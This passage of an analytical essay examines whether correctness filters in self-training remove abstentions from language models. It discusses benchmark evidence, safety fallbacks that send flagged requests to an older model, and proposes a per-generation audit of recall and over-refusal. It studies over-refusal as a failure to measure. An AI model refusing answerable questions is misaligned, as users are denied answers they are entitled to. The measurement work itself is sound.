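The index ranks models less consistently than plain accuracy does. Across eight test settings, agreement between rankings was 0.47 for the index and 0.87 for accuracy, where 1 means identical rankings. Pan and colleagues stress that the index's rankings hold up better than those of other measures once the effects of accuracy and refusal rate are removed. That supports using the index alongside accuracy and refusal rate rather than in place of them.

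Omniscience has no second pass, so its results can't show how many of Carbon's abstentions were over-refusals. We can set a rough limit by assuming that Carbon knows no more than Fable 5.1. Its accuracy would then rise from 59% to at most 68% if it had to answer everything, so it could correctly answer at most about a quarter of the questions it left without a full answer. If Carbon knows more than Fable 5.1, the share could be higher.

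### Why the finished model is poor evidence about the filter

Suppose a model abstains on 22% of questions before self-training. One developer's filter lowers this to 2%, and a later stage that rewards abstention raises it to 25%. Another developer keeps abstentions in the data, so the rate stays at 22% until the later stage raises it to 25%. The finished models abstain at the same rate, even though the first lost nearly all of its abstentions during self-training.

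Gemini 4's low hallucination rate shows that the finished model often abstains, but it doesn't show that Google keeps abstentions in its filtered data. Even if a filter removed them, a later training stage could have raised the abstention rate, as preference optimization did in the Tülu 3 models, and so could a system prompt.

Evidence of fewer abstentions is just as ambiguous. Fable 5.1 abstains less than Fable 5, as we would expect if a correctness filter had been applied over successive generations. But a binary reward in reinforcement learning would have the same effect, and so would a deliberate decision to make the model more helpful. A model that has learned more facts should also abstain less.

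A tested product may be more than one model, because Anthropic's safeguards can pass a flagged request from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8. In its June tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly scientific questions, and included the older model's answers in Fable 5's results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including the fallback answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. Safety refusals can therefore change a score meant to measure knowledge.

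Developers also have a new reason to add abstention late in training. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for it, but the Intelligence Index now does. Accuracy on Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate for another 5%. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, leads the index with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That score combines nine tests, so it doesn't show how often the model abstains.

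Developers' disclosures fill only part of the gap. Meta described its refusal data for Llama 3. DeepSeek reported the size of its filtered dataset, but its judging prompt has only two verdicts, so a rejected abstention would look the same as a rejected mistake. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 abstains less, but that describes only the finished model. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between the training summary for the newer Mythos 5.2 and earlier summaries. Judging a filter requires knowing how many abstentions the model generated for the training set and how many the developer kept.

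### An audit for each generation

A developer could find out what its filter does with four additions to the normal process:

1. Grade every sampled response as right, wrong or an abstention before filtering, and count the abstentions again afterwards. In the 1,000-question example, the count would fall from 880 to none.
2. Save a copy of the model before and after fine-tuning on the filtered data, and after each later stage. Test every copy with the same prompt and without a product's system prompt or fallback model.
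3. Use two fixed, private sets of questions, one unanswerable and one made up of questions that the first generation did not know. Let the model abstain, then require an answer to every question in the second set that it declined.
4. Report recall and over-refusal separately for each copy and generation. Add a fixed set of questions that the first generation did know, because over-refusal can also develop there.

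The required answers are necessary because a newer model may have learned the answers to questions that were once unknown. Suppose that the first generation abstains on 120 of 200 unknown questions, and the next abstains on only 90 of them. Recall seems to have fallen from 60% to 45%. But if the newer model can now answer 50 of the questions and abstains on 5 of those, it still abstains on 85 of the 150 that it doesn't know. Its recall is therefore 57%, and most of the apparent drop came from the model learning answers.

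The question sets also have to stay the same. Artificial Analysis replaced and corrected many of its questions for version 1.1 and removed the 600 it had published. Such changes keep a public leaderboard useful but make scores from different model generations incomparable. A developer could keep a private audit set unchanged for longer if it kept the set out of the training data.

With 1,000 questions and a recall near 50%, a difference of less than about 4 points between two generations could easily be chance, if the two results are treated as independent samples. Detecting a 2-point loss, like the one in the smaller Tülu 3 model's final stage, would take nearly 5,000 questions. Such losses matter if they add up over generations, so the developer should also compare each new model with the first one.
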